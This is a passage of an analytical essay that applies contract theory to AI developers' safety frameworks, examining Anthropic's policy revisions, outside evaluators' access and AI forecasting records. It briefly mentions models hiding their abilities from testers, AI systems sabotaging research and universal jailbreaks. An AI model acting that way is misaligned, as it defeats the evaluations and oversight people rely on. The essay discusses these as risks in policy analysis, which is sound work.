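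The theorem that indescribable events do no harm also assumes that the parties know the same things. Kunimoto (2008), in *Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage*, showed that being unable to describe events can harm the parties if each has private information both when they sign and when they trade. The theorem still holds if they are equally informed when they sign, even if each later learns things that the other does not.

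Maskin and Tirole's widget example suggests one way this could happen. Careful work turns the widget blue, and careless work turns it red. Suppose the worker knows before signing that he is careful, but the owner does not. If they could describe the colours, he could prove it by offering to accept no pay for a red widget, which a careless worker would avoid doing. If neither has thought of the colours, he cannot make that offer, and the owner cannot tell him from a careless worker.

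A developer knows much more than the public when it writes its framework, because its staff have seen the results of unreleased models and have internal forecasts of what the next ones will do. When Anthropic first set its requirements for highly capable models, readers had no good way to judge how soon the company would have to meet them. A developer could set a threshold it privately expects not to reach for years, or choose vague wording for a danger it already suspects. A cautious developer might write the same text for honest reasons, and readers would find it hard to tell the two developers apart.

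### Small doubts

Even a slight difference in knowledge can make a challenge procedure fail. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, give an example in which a good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. The buyer announces a value and pays that price. If she announces 10, the seller may challenge her. If he does, she pays a fine of 9 and can buy the good for 6. If she buys it, the seller receives both payments. If she refuses, he also pays a fine of 9, and a lottery decides which of them gets the good.

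If both know that the good is worth 14, a lie by the buyer leads to a challenge and leaves her with 14 − 6 − 9 = −1. Honesty leaves her with 0, so she tells the truth.

Now suppose that each of them sees only a signal of the value. Both signals are nearly always right, but the buyer's is more reliable. The seller expects her to be honest, so if he sees a high signal and she announces 10, he concludes that his own signal was wrong and doesn't challenge her. The buyer can predict this, so she has no reason to be honest and announces 10 whatever she has seen. This is true however rare the errors are. The procedure still fails if the two can vary their behaviour at random.

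A procedure with several stages can achieve outcomes that no single round of announcements could guarantee, but Aghion and colleagues proved more generally that there are always some arbitrarily small doubts under which such a procedure can go wrong. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues in response that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and it considers only a restricted class of doubts. That defence is reasonable for a buyer who knows what she wants, but it helps less with AI safety, where the doubt is about what a model can do and the developer may not know either.

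An evaluator could easily make the seller's mistake. If it trusts a developer and gets a worrying result that the developer's larger team did not get, it may reasonably suspect its own test, and the more it trusts the developer, the less weight it will give its own evidence.

Aghion and colleagues found that ownership can help where contracts fail. Suppose a seller can always sell a good elsewhere for 10, and his investment makes it more likely that the good will be worth 14 to a particular buyer. Only the buyer learns its value. The seller offers it to her for just under 14. She accepts if it is worth 14 to her, and otherwise he sells it elsewhere. He keeps nearly all of the extra 4, so he invests about the right amount. If he could not sell it elsewhere, he would have to keep the price low enough for a buyer who valued it at 10. A buyer who valued it at 14 could get that price too, so the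 seller's investment would earn him nothing.

This seller is protected by his right to refuse, which he can use without knowing the truth. The equivalent for AI would be a body that could withhold permission for a release until the developer persuaded it. This is again a matter of residual control rights, because the body's power to refuse would matter more than any clause about payoffs.

### Laboratory tests

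In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind on 348 students in Melbourne, half playing buyers and half sellers. The good was worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, in laboratory money, and she announced a value and paid half of it. If the seller challenged her, she paid a fine of 25 and could buy the good for slightly more than her announced value. If she bought it, the seller received the fine. If she refused, there was no trade and the seller also lost 25.

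The experimenters drew coloured balls from a container to tell the students the value. Each student played ten rounds in which the colour was always right and ten in which it was wrong either 5% or 10% of the time.

| How often the signals were right | Buyers with a high signal who announced a low value | Sellers with a high signal who challenged a low announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 30.8% | 93.4% |
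| 95% of the time | 45.9% | 85.2% |
| 90% of the time | 52.2% | 88.6% |

Truthful reporting by buyers with a high signal fell from 69% to 48% as the signals became less accurate. In a follow-up, signals that were right 99% of the time led to about as much lying as signals that were right 95% of the time.

The buyers' lies under perfect information are harder to explain, since sellers challenged nearly all of them and buyers lost money by lying. To find out why buyers lied, the experimenters ran further sessions with 90 people and paid them for accurate predictions. Sellers challenged 9% of truthful high announcements, but buyers expected them to challenge 30%. Sellers challenged 85% of lies, while buyers expected them to challenge 59%.

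These errors were large enough to reverse the incentives. An honest buyer with a good worth 70 earned 35 if the seller didn't challenge her and lost 25 if he did. If she lied, she earned 60 unchallenged and 20 challenged. At the rates at which sellers actually made challenges, a buyer would earn about 29.5 on average by being honest and about 26 by lying. At the rates buyers expected, she would earn only about 17 by being honest and about 36.5 by lying. Most buyers who told the truth also held beliefs that made lying look more profitable, so their honesty seems to have come from scruple rather than from the fines.

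The experimenters then stopped sellers from challenging high announcements. Lying fell sharply when the signals were perfect but remained common when they were not. The result with perfect signals is an argument for letting AI developers report that a model has crossed a danger threshold without having to fear a dispute over the report. The result with imperfect signals limits what this protection could achieve, because tests of AI models are never perfect signals.

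Fines also cause resentment. In a 2021 study of these procedures, Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening found that buyers retaliate against sellers who challenge them, even when the challenge is justified. Aghion and colleagues quote estimates from an earlier version of the study, which suggest that a buyer would give up between 17 and 46 cents to take a dollar from such a seller. In the Melbourne experiment, the experimenters set the cost of retaliation at 60 cents per dollar so that buyers would rarely retaliate.

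How students behave when playing for small sums is weak evidence of how an AI company's lawyers and executives would decide. But a developer may be able to retaliate against an evaluator with little harm to itself, by narrowing the evaluator's access or letting an agreement lapse.

### Companies that cannot pay

A fine deters only a company that can pay it. A company whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause behaves as if a disaster would cost only what it owns, so it takes too little care. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986.

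He also showed that the form of liability matters. Suppose a disaster would cost the public 1,000, and the developer has assets of only 100. A precaution costing 4.5 would cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%, saving the public 40 on average.

- **If the developer is liable for any disaster**, the precaution cuts its expected payment from 5 to 1. It saves 4 by spending 4.5, so it does not bother.
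- **If the developer is liable only when it has skipped the precaution**, taking it cuts the expected payment from 5 to nothing. It saves 5 by spending 4.5, so it takes the precaution.

Liability for carelessness therefore works for some companies that could not pay for all the harm they cause, but with these numbers it too fails if the developer has less than 90.

Inspecting developers before any harm occurs would allow much smaller fines. A fine of 5 for skipping the precaution would be enough if it were certain to be imposed, and a developer with assets of 10 could pay it. Fines for misleading reports can also be smaller than the cost of a catastrophe, since they only need to exceed what the developer gains by misleading people. A developer's inability to pay for a catastrophe is thus a reason to check its conduct early, provided that somebody can see what it is doing and has the authority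 to impose the fine.

### What outside reviewers can repair

By late 2026 some outsiders had considerable access to information inside AI companies. Six METR staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, which compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

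This kind of access can close much of the gap between what a developer knows and what its reviewers know when the developer applies its framework. Reviewers can compare a risk report with the test results behind it and check whether a promised safeguard is running. Liability for carelessness or an early fine would require such checks.

It does less about the gap in knowledge that existed when the developer wrote the text. Anthropic's version 3.4 and OpenAI's 2025 framework were both in force before these arrangements began. Kunimoto's result implies that unequal knowledge at the drafting stage lets indescribable events do harm, so reviewers would also need to see proposed amendments, and the forecasts behind them, before the developer adopts the amendments.

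Access also does not remove the doubts that METR and Anthropic both had about the evidence, and much smaller doubts were enough to defeat the seller in the theoretical example. Reviewers could guard against his mistake by recording their own judgement before they read the developer's. OpenAI's use of several assessors may also help if their scopes overlap, because an assessor that gets a worrying result can compare it with the others' results before deciding that its own test was at fault.

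Anthropic's redactions kept readers of METR's November assessment from judging the strength of the evidence themselves. The public still has to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic's permission for access.

METR has access comparable to a bank examiner's, but an examiner works for an agency that can order a bank to stop what it is doing, and METR has no such authority.

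## Whether anyone can assign odds to harms they have not imagined

A regulator with full access to a developer and the power to fine it would still struggle to enforce a promise about outcomes if nobody had worked out what the outcomes might be. Maskin and Tirole's theorem applies to parties who cannot describe future events but can put odds on their gains and losses. Someone who has no concept of a danger may be unable to assign those odds.

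Economists usually calculate an expected loss by listing the possible states of the world, multiplying the loss in each by its probability, and adding up the results. A danger missing from the list adds nothing to the total. Leaving it out is different from giving it a probability of zero, which requires having considered the danger and ruled it out. Someone who had done that would happily bet against it, but someone unaware of the danger has no opinion to bet on.

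### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Oliver Hart once planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid him to put the driveway where he wanted it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, used his example to ask whether the standard models can represent such a person at all. In those models, a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues proposed three requirements for real unawareness, which for a homeowner who has never thought of the regulations come to this:

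- She does not know that the regulations forbid her driveway, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- She can never know that she is unaware of these particular regulations, because knowing it would make her aware of them.
- She is also unaware of being unaware of them.

These seemingly harmless requirements conflict with a basic feature of the standard models, in which a person knows whatever is true in every state. Since the homeowner can never know that she is unaware of the regulations, the statement "she does not know that she is unaware" is true in every state, so she must know it. But if she is unaware of the regulations, she is also unaware of her own unawareness, which means she does not know that the statement is true. The contradiction can be avoided only if she was aware of the regulations all along.

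In symbols, let U(E) be the states in which she is unaware of an event E, K(E) the states in which she knows that E is true, and Ω the set of all states. The sign ¬ means "not", and ⊆ means "lies within". Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅,

so there is no state in which she is unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption, that a person recognises obvious truths about the things she is aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains". The result was hardly better, because anyone unaware of one thing then had to be unaware of everything and know nothing.

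In these models, a state describes a way the world might be, both as the economist sees it and as the person in the model sees it. Dekel and colleagues traced the problem to this double role. The homeowner's version should leave out the regulations, because the homeowner is unaware of them. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a more general model that allows unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that Dekel and colleagues did not establish that the standard models fail, and that there is no reason why those models could not represent two of the three kinds of awareness it distinguishes.

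The theorem shows how easily an economist can assume away the problem of unimagined harms. A model that gives drafters a probability for every state has already given them some idea of every state, if only as "a loss of 1,000 from some cause or other". But the theorem is about a modelling tool, so it does not prove that people cannot forecast harms they have not imagined.

### Knowing that the list is incomplete

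A person may well know that there is something she is unaware of without knowing what it is, as Dekel and colleagues point out. They give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who did not foresee a disease like AIDS. She might still have agreed that new diseases would appear, and she could have estimated how often from the rate at which they had appeared before.

A developer can add "some other catastrophe" to its list of possible harms. Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a theory of people who expect to make discoveries they cannot yet imagine. These people hold beliefs about how likely a discovery is and put a value on consequences that may not exist. The theory describes how they can choose consistently, but their estimates can still be badly wrong.

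Better numbers would have to come from experience. Suppose a developer looked back at 40 serious incidents and found that 6 were of a kind missing from its list at the time. It could reasonably estimate a 15% chance that the next one would also be missing. But this method only works for incidents that happen fairly often, and nobody has a record of 40 AI catastrophes. The count also gives little information about how bad the next unlisted harm could be, and expected loss depends on severity as much as on the odds.

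### Events that no list of features captures

People may also understand an event quite well and still be unable to write it down. In 1964, US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart declined to define the pornography he thought a state could ban, adding, "But I know it when I see it." *Undescribable Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) models this situation mathematically.

Two people dislike risk. An event called Z will determine which of them receives 1 and which receives nothing, and both know that its probability is, say, one half. They would like to insure each other so that each ends up with a half. Afterwards, a court will be able to see everything about the world. A complete description of the world is an endless list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the sky is blue, and a contract can mention any finite number of them.

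For some events, no such contract helps. One could construct such an event, Z, by tossing a coin for every possible state to decide whether it belongs to Z. Half of the states in which the sky is blue would then belong to Z, as would half of those in which the sky is blue and the river is high, and adding further details would not change the proportion. A payment that depends on the sky and the river therefore only adds another gamble, so the best contract the two parties can write is no better than none. Yet they know the odds of Z and can calculate what any contract is worth to them on average.

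The parties might prefer a contract written in gains and losses, under which whoever receives the 1 pays the other a half, with no description of Z. Al-Najjar and colleagues accept that the parties could hope to make the outcome depend on Z only through a procedure in which they report what has happened, like the one Maskin describes. The result is therefore evidence against contracts that list features. It leaves contracts that promise outcomes as the alternative, and these still have problems with renegotiation and private information.

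A developer writing a capability threshold can be in much the same position. It may have a fair idea of how likely a dangerous model is, and expect its staff to recognise one, but it has to define the threshold using features such as test scores. Anthropic's difficulty in defining its threshold for automated research may be an example.

Test scores usually carry some information. Al-Najjar and colleagues also considered cases where features partly predict the event, and found that the best finite contract uses whatever the features predict and ignores the rest. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A biology test flags 200 models, of which 80 are dangerous, and clears 800, of which 20 are dangerous. A threshold based on the test catches 80 of the 100 dangerous models and burdens 120 harmless ones. If no further test can separate the remaining 20 from the harmless models that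 were also cleared, a more detailed threshold will not find them, and only somebody's judgement of the particular model might.

The extreme result depends on a model in which every state has a probability of zero but an endless list of them has a total probability of one, which the ordinary rules of probability do not allow. Al-Najjar and colleagues proved that under the ordinary rules, a long enough finite description can approximate an undescribable event as closely as anyone likes. They conclude that a formal theory of undescribable events requires the unusual probabilities. A sceptic could conclude instead that descriptions generally improve as they get longer. The difference may not matter much to a developer, since a threshold that required ten thousand tests would be little more useful than one that nobody could write.

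### What a discovery does to earlier beliefs

In Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising beliefs, evidence rules out some possibilities and the probabilities of the others grow in proportion. This method has no step for adding a possibility that was never on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for that case in *Reverse Bayesianism*. A person who discovers a new possibility takes probability away from the old ones while keeping the ratios between them the same.

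Suppose a developer gives a new model a 0.80 chance of causing no serious harm, a 0.15 chance of helping criminals break into computer systems, and a 0.05 chance of helping somebody make a weapon. Its staff then discover a danger nobody had thought of and give it a probability of 0.20. The three original probabilities must now add up to 0.80, so the developer multiplies each by 0.80 and gets 0.64, 0.12 and 0.04, which keeps break-ins three times as likely as a weapon.

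The rule fixes these ratios but does not determine the 0.20. If break-ins would cost 100, a weapon 400 and the new danger 1,000, the expected loss depends almost entirely on the number that the theory leaves open:

| Probability of the new danger | No serious harm | Break-ins | Weapon | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet discovered | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 35 |
| 0.02 | 0.784 | 0.147 | 0.049 | 54.3 |
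| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 228 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 517.5 |

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that they cannot predict the probability of the new event, but reply that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a person's initial probabilities come from either. That is a fair defence of their theory, but it does not help the drafters of a payoff-based contract, who need that probability before the discovery, when their best estimate of the loss is still 35.

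Philosophers also dispute whether the ratios between the old probabilities should stay fixed. If staff discovered that models could hide their abilities from testers, the developer would have reason to cut its estimate for "no serious harm" proportionally more than its other estimates, because that estimate relied on the tests. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

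An unknown cause of a familiar harm is less of a problem for a forecaster than an outcome no one has imagined. Columbus could have listed sinking, turning back and reaching India among the possible results of his voyage, but he could not have listed finding a new continent. Yellow fever was already a familiar disease when the French tried to build the Panama Canal. Karni and Vierø recount that French doctors there stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. A hospital could have forecast its yellow fever deaths from its own records without anyone suspecting the mosquitoes.

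So people can put odds on a harm whose cause they have never imagined, as long as the harm itself is familiar. This is the strongest case for making commitments about outcomes, since an AI system might well cause familiar harms, such as epidemics or power cuts, in unfamiliar ways. But the parties in Maskin and Tirole's model must also know how their own investments change the odds, and the French doctors were badly wrong about the effect of their treatment. They could have sincerely promised to reduce deaths while continuing to bleed their patients.

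### The cost of foresight

Some events go unforeseen only because nobody spent enough time thinking about them. Tirole (2009), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, starts from the fact that it takes time and effort to think of contingencies, design clauses for them and work out what the clauses imply, so the parties rely on rules of thumb and leave the contract incomplete. How far ahead they look depends partly on who would benefit from doing so.

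Suppose a developer could pay outside specialists $2 million to look for new dangers, with a one-in-ten chance that they find and prevent one that would otherwise do $100 million of harm. On average, the search would prevent $10 million of harm. But if only $15 million of the $100 million would fall on the developer, its own expected gain is $1.5 million, which is less than the search costs, so it doesn't pay for it. For this reason, a developer drafting its own framework is likely to put too little effort into looking for new dangers, even if its staff are careful.

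Tirole (2007) argued in an earlier draft, *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts*, that private contracts may instead be too complete. A buyer might pay a lawyer 3 to think of a contingency and draft a clause that shifts 5 from the seller to her. The contract is more complete, but the buyer and seller together are 3 poorer. Foresight in a safety framework is less likely to be wasteful in this way, because it mostly prevents harm rather than transferring money.

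Tirole also argued in the draft that short-term contracts are partly a cause of incompleteness as well as a response to it. People who will soon write a new contract have less reason to think far ahead in this one. A developer that can amend its framework whenever its board agrees has a similar reason to put off hard thinking, which is a drawback of easy revision.

One rule of thumb that saves a lot of work is to copy another developer's framework, as many did with Anthropic's. But a danger missing from the original is likely to be missing from the copies too, so agreement between frameworks is weak evidence that their list of dangers is complete.

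### Keeping quiet about a known danger

A danger can also be missing from a text because one side knew of it and did not mention it. In *Incorporating unawareness into contract theory*, Filiz-Ozbay (2012) studied an insurer who knows more than the customer about what can go wrong and chooses which contingencies to mention. She found that in some equilibria (outcomes in which neither side would gain by acting differently), the insurer deliberately offers an incomplete contract.

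An insurer might do better by staying silent about a risk. Suppose covering a house against subsidence, which the customer has never heard of, would cost him 5 on average. If he mentions it, she has to decide how likely it is, and no rule for revising beliefs can give her the odds. She guesses that it is very rare and offers only 1 more for the cover. He therefore gains nothing by mentioning it, so he stays silent, and she buys a policy that she wrongly believes covers everything.

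A developer has the same advantage over the public. Naming a new danger invites demands for a threshold and safeguards, while readers who have never thought of the danger will not notice that it is missing. This is harder to correct than the unequal knowledge in Kunimoto's model. A reader who knows that she lacks a figure, such as the date by which a developer expects to reach a threshold, can ask for it, but she cannot ask about a danger she has never thought of. Filiz-Ozbay's result implies that outsiders cannot tell from the text alone whether a developer left out a danger through ignorance or by choice, though it does not show that any AI developer has kept quiet in this way.

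Filiz-Ozbay found that competition between equally knowledgeable insurers makes the customer more aware. One plausible reason is that an insurer can win her business by pointing out what a rival's policy leaves out. AI developers have less reason to do this, because the people a framework protects do not choose between frameworks, and no developer gains an advantage by pointing out a danger that all developers' models share. Independent researchers have a stronger incentive to disclose new dangers, because they can build a reputation by finding them.

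### The record of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts about AI, including his own, with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

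| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
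| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

Todd had put the chance of that last event by the end of 2027 at 7%. He says his early forecasts predicted progress that was too slow partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Other forecasters predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

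All these forecasters knew what they were forecasting. Someone who expects a score of 32% and sees 94% has misjudged the speed of a known trend. A safety framework can handle that error fairly well if it ties safeguards to a level of ability rather than a date. Its instructions then still apply if AI reaches that level years early, although the safeguards may not be ready. But it has no instructions for a kind of harm its drafters missed, even if that harm arrives slowly.

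Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo predicted what the world would look like in 2026. His technical forecasts mostly held up, including the move from chatbots to agents. But he expected a much larger surge of AI propaganda than actually came, and he now thinks he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would shift people's political views. He was better at predicting what models could do than what people would do with them, and most harms depend on both. Still, he overestimated harms he had imagined, which is different from failing to imagine one.

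To measure omissions, someone would have to start with the harms that occurred and check whether earlier lists included them. This would be hard to do fairly, because a heading as broad as "cyberattacks" can seem to cover almost any incident involving a computer, even if the drafters had something different in mind.

Underestimating the speed of AI progress does make omissions more likely. Suppose a developer reviews its list of dangers every six months, based on how much progress it expects in that time. If models improve twice as fast as expected, twice as much new ability arrives between reviews, and the drafters have no more time to imagine what could go wrong with it.

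## Whether Anthropic's revisions answered unforeseen events

Nobody has counted the AI dangers that drafters failed to imagine, but Anthropic has recorded what it changed in its safety policy and, for most changes, why. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. If fixed commitments usually fail because of unforeseen events, such events should account for a good share of the eight revisions.

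The table sorts the main changes in Anthropic's changelog into four easily confused situations: Anthropic had not imagined the event, had misdescribed it, had knowingly left it open, or had provided for it in a way it later disliked.

| Date | Change | Situation | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Autonomous replication became a checkpoint instead of a threshold | Misdescribed | Anthropic chose the trigger before it understood the threat, then decided it was too low |
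| October 2024 | An affirmative case replaced fixed tests | Unimagined, as a possibility | Anthropic feared that preset tests would miss new risks, but named none that they had missed |
| October 2024 | The interval between rounds of tests went from three months to six | Provided for | The old rule already set an interval, though Anthropic called its definition ambiguous, and keeping to it led to rushed tests |
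| October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Left open | People had long discussed the danger, and the first version left the later safety levels largely undefined |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Left open | Anthropic was settling which abilities would call for more than its third safety level |
| March 2025 | The research threshold became two | Misdescribed | One heading had covered two very different levels of ability |
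| May 2025 | A security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones | Provided for | The old text already dealt with insiders and drew the line elsewhere |
| February 2026 | The unilateral commitment to pause ended | Provided for | Earlier versions already had an exception for careless competitors |
| February 2026 | Required arguments replaced lists of controls for future models | Left open | Anthropic could not yet specify the right controls |
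| April 2026 | Anthropic defined what it means for AI progress to double | Misdescribed | Readers could take the old words in two ways |
| May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons became narrower | Misdescribed | Read literally, it covered many ordinary models |
| July 2026 | The research threshold became narrower | Misdescribed | The wording did not settle a case that came up in discussion |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, receive unredacted risk reports | Provided for | The rule was clear, but Anthropic had grown and wanted to protect sensitive details |

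None of these changes followed the discovery of an unforeseen danger. Five corrected the wording of a rule, four relaxed a rule that already covered the case, and three filled in details that Anthropic had left for later. Anthropic replaced fixed tests as a precaution against surprises in general.

Anthropic wrote both the rules and the explanations for changing them, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The company cannot list in a changelog a danger it has not noticed, and if it had missed something important, it might prefer to call the revision a clarification. The wording and dates are more reliable than the stated motives because anyone can compare two published versions. Most of the changes to existing rules made them easier to satisfy, which is equally consistent with the original rules having been too strict and with their having begun to cost the company money.

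The same doubt applies to the lapses Anthropic disclosed in October 2024. Reviewing its first year, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its policy. One was the round of tests that finished three days late. Staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin that the policy required between current models and a threshold. Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by tracking such omissions, and in the other three cases it changed or clarified the text. It judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. That may be right, but a company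 that amends a rule after missing it will end up compliant whether or not the rule was a good one.

Some critics credit Anthropic with candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that the August 2026 report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, though he added that this assumes it was not leaving out the worst.

### Autonomous replication and fixed tests

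Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model was capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is roughly the ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Since October 2024, a model with this ability has only triggered more tests and faster work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", and that it had come to believe the abilities it first considered did not call for the third safety level.

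A harsher critic could reclassify this change as "provided for", since the old rule specified what the company should do and the company changed its mind. But Anthropic's explanation is believable because the company is in effect admitting that its first threshold was a guess.

The explanation overlooks that a trigger a company guesses at before it understands the threats also works as a general alarm. Once Anthropic understood some threats better, it no longer needed the alarm for those, but the alarm might still have helped with threats nobody yet understood. Supporters of firm commitments could reasonably have kept it for this reason, even though that would have meant heavy safeguards on models that were probably harmless.

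Of Anthropic's revisions, the replacement of fixed tests bears most directly on unforeseen events. Anthropic had previously specified its tests in advance. From October 2024 it had to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold, because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks" or be too conservative. Suppose the preset tests check three ways a model might help someone make a known toxin, and the model finds a fourth. The model would still pass the tests, but a company that has to argue that the model is far from the threshold must deal with the fourth way as soon as anyone there learns of it.

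The affirmative case covers unexpected routes to a listed ability, but Anthropic does not have to make a case about abilities missing from the list. When Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at cyberattacks in 2026, the policy had no threshold for this ability. The change also made outside checking harder. Although Anthropic took on a heavier burden of proof, it gained the freedom to choose the evidence and dropped some figures that outsiders could have checked, such as a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities.

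### Insiders

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that the security standard for its third safety level had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning employees whom a capable government has recruited or coerced. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level depends on large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards, is more likely to cause this than theft, and few employees could steal the model anyway. For automated research, the company was worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

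The argument about sabotage is sound, but the one about weapons has a weakness. The small number of employees capable of stealing the weights makes theft less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage, because a single thief who published the weights could supply as many people as a jailbreak would. Even if theft is less likely than a jailbreak, it can still be too likely to ignore.

The old text explicitly excluded one class of insiders and covered the rest, so Anthropic cannot have overlooked them. Anthropic cited no new event in its changelog, and it activated the third level's safeguards that same month, when the old wording would have begun to apply. In Anthropic's favour, Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access, so the amendment did settle a real dispute, though it adopted the less demanding reading.

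### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic ended its unilateral commitment to pause on the grounds that careless competitors might press ahead. METR's 2023 text on policies of this kind had already anticipated this case and proposed an escape clause for it, and the first two versions of Anthropic's policy both had such exceptions.

An escape clause keeps the rule and states the conditions under which the company may set it aside. If the company invokes the clause, staff and the public have a definite moment to ask whether those conditions hold. Anthropic instead rewrote the rule before the conditions held. By its own account, the situation "has not yet arisen".

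Acting early has advantages. A company that expects to use its escape clause may mislead people by keeping the promise to pause as its most prominent commitment. It is also better to debate the rule before a finished model is awaiting release and every week of delay costs money. The collective action problem is also real, even if one disagrees with the remedy.

Version 3 preserves part of what an escape clause would do. Suppose Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how much this affected its decision. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to "strongly consider" pausing even where its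 formal commitments don't apply.

Version 3 differs from a rule with an escape clause, which would require a company to stop if it could neither make its models safe nor meet the conditions for escape. Under version 3, Anthropic has promised to delay only if it is clearly in the lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic has yet to match them.

Karnofsky's "grey zone", in which tests cannot show whether a risk is low or high, might be a stronger example of an unforeseen event, but the 2024 version of the policy already covered that case by putting the burden of proof on Anthropic. The policy's introduction also attributes the 2026 change to competition.

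### The threshold for automated research

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development. It reasoned that such systems could lead to rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced its ability to evaluate new risks. People had speculated about the danger of self-improving machines for decades.

Anthropic split the threshold in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the rate at which AI systems scale. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. By February 2026, Anthropic found it difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold. It published version 3.0 two weeks after conceding this.

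The current text has no entry-level research threshold. Anthropic now recommends an argument about sabotage once developers rely heavily on a model that could plausibly commit it. The argument addresses much the same risk more directly, but a specific research ability no longer triggers it. Anthropic concedes that it "may be sensible" to add research thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

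A company now meets the remaining threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

### What it means for progress to double

Version 3.0 described the second route as fitting two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of the people working on AI. Anthropic adopted the first reading in April 2026.

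The policy now includes a worked example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they produce a 9-fold gain (3 × 3). A company that has doubled its pace makes two normal years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples that year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient (81 / 3), which would normally take three years.

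The two readings are a long way apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. To speed up the improvement of algorithms by some factor, AI must then multiply the researchers' labour by the square of that factor. Three times as fast therefore takes nine times as much labour. Merely doubling the labour would make algorithms improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. With Anthropic's figures, the overall pace would rise by only about a fifth:

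(1 + 1.41) / 2 ≈ 1.21.

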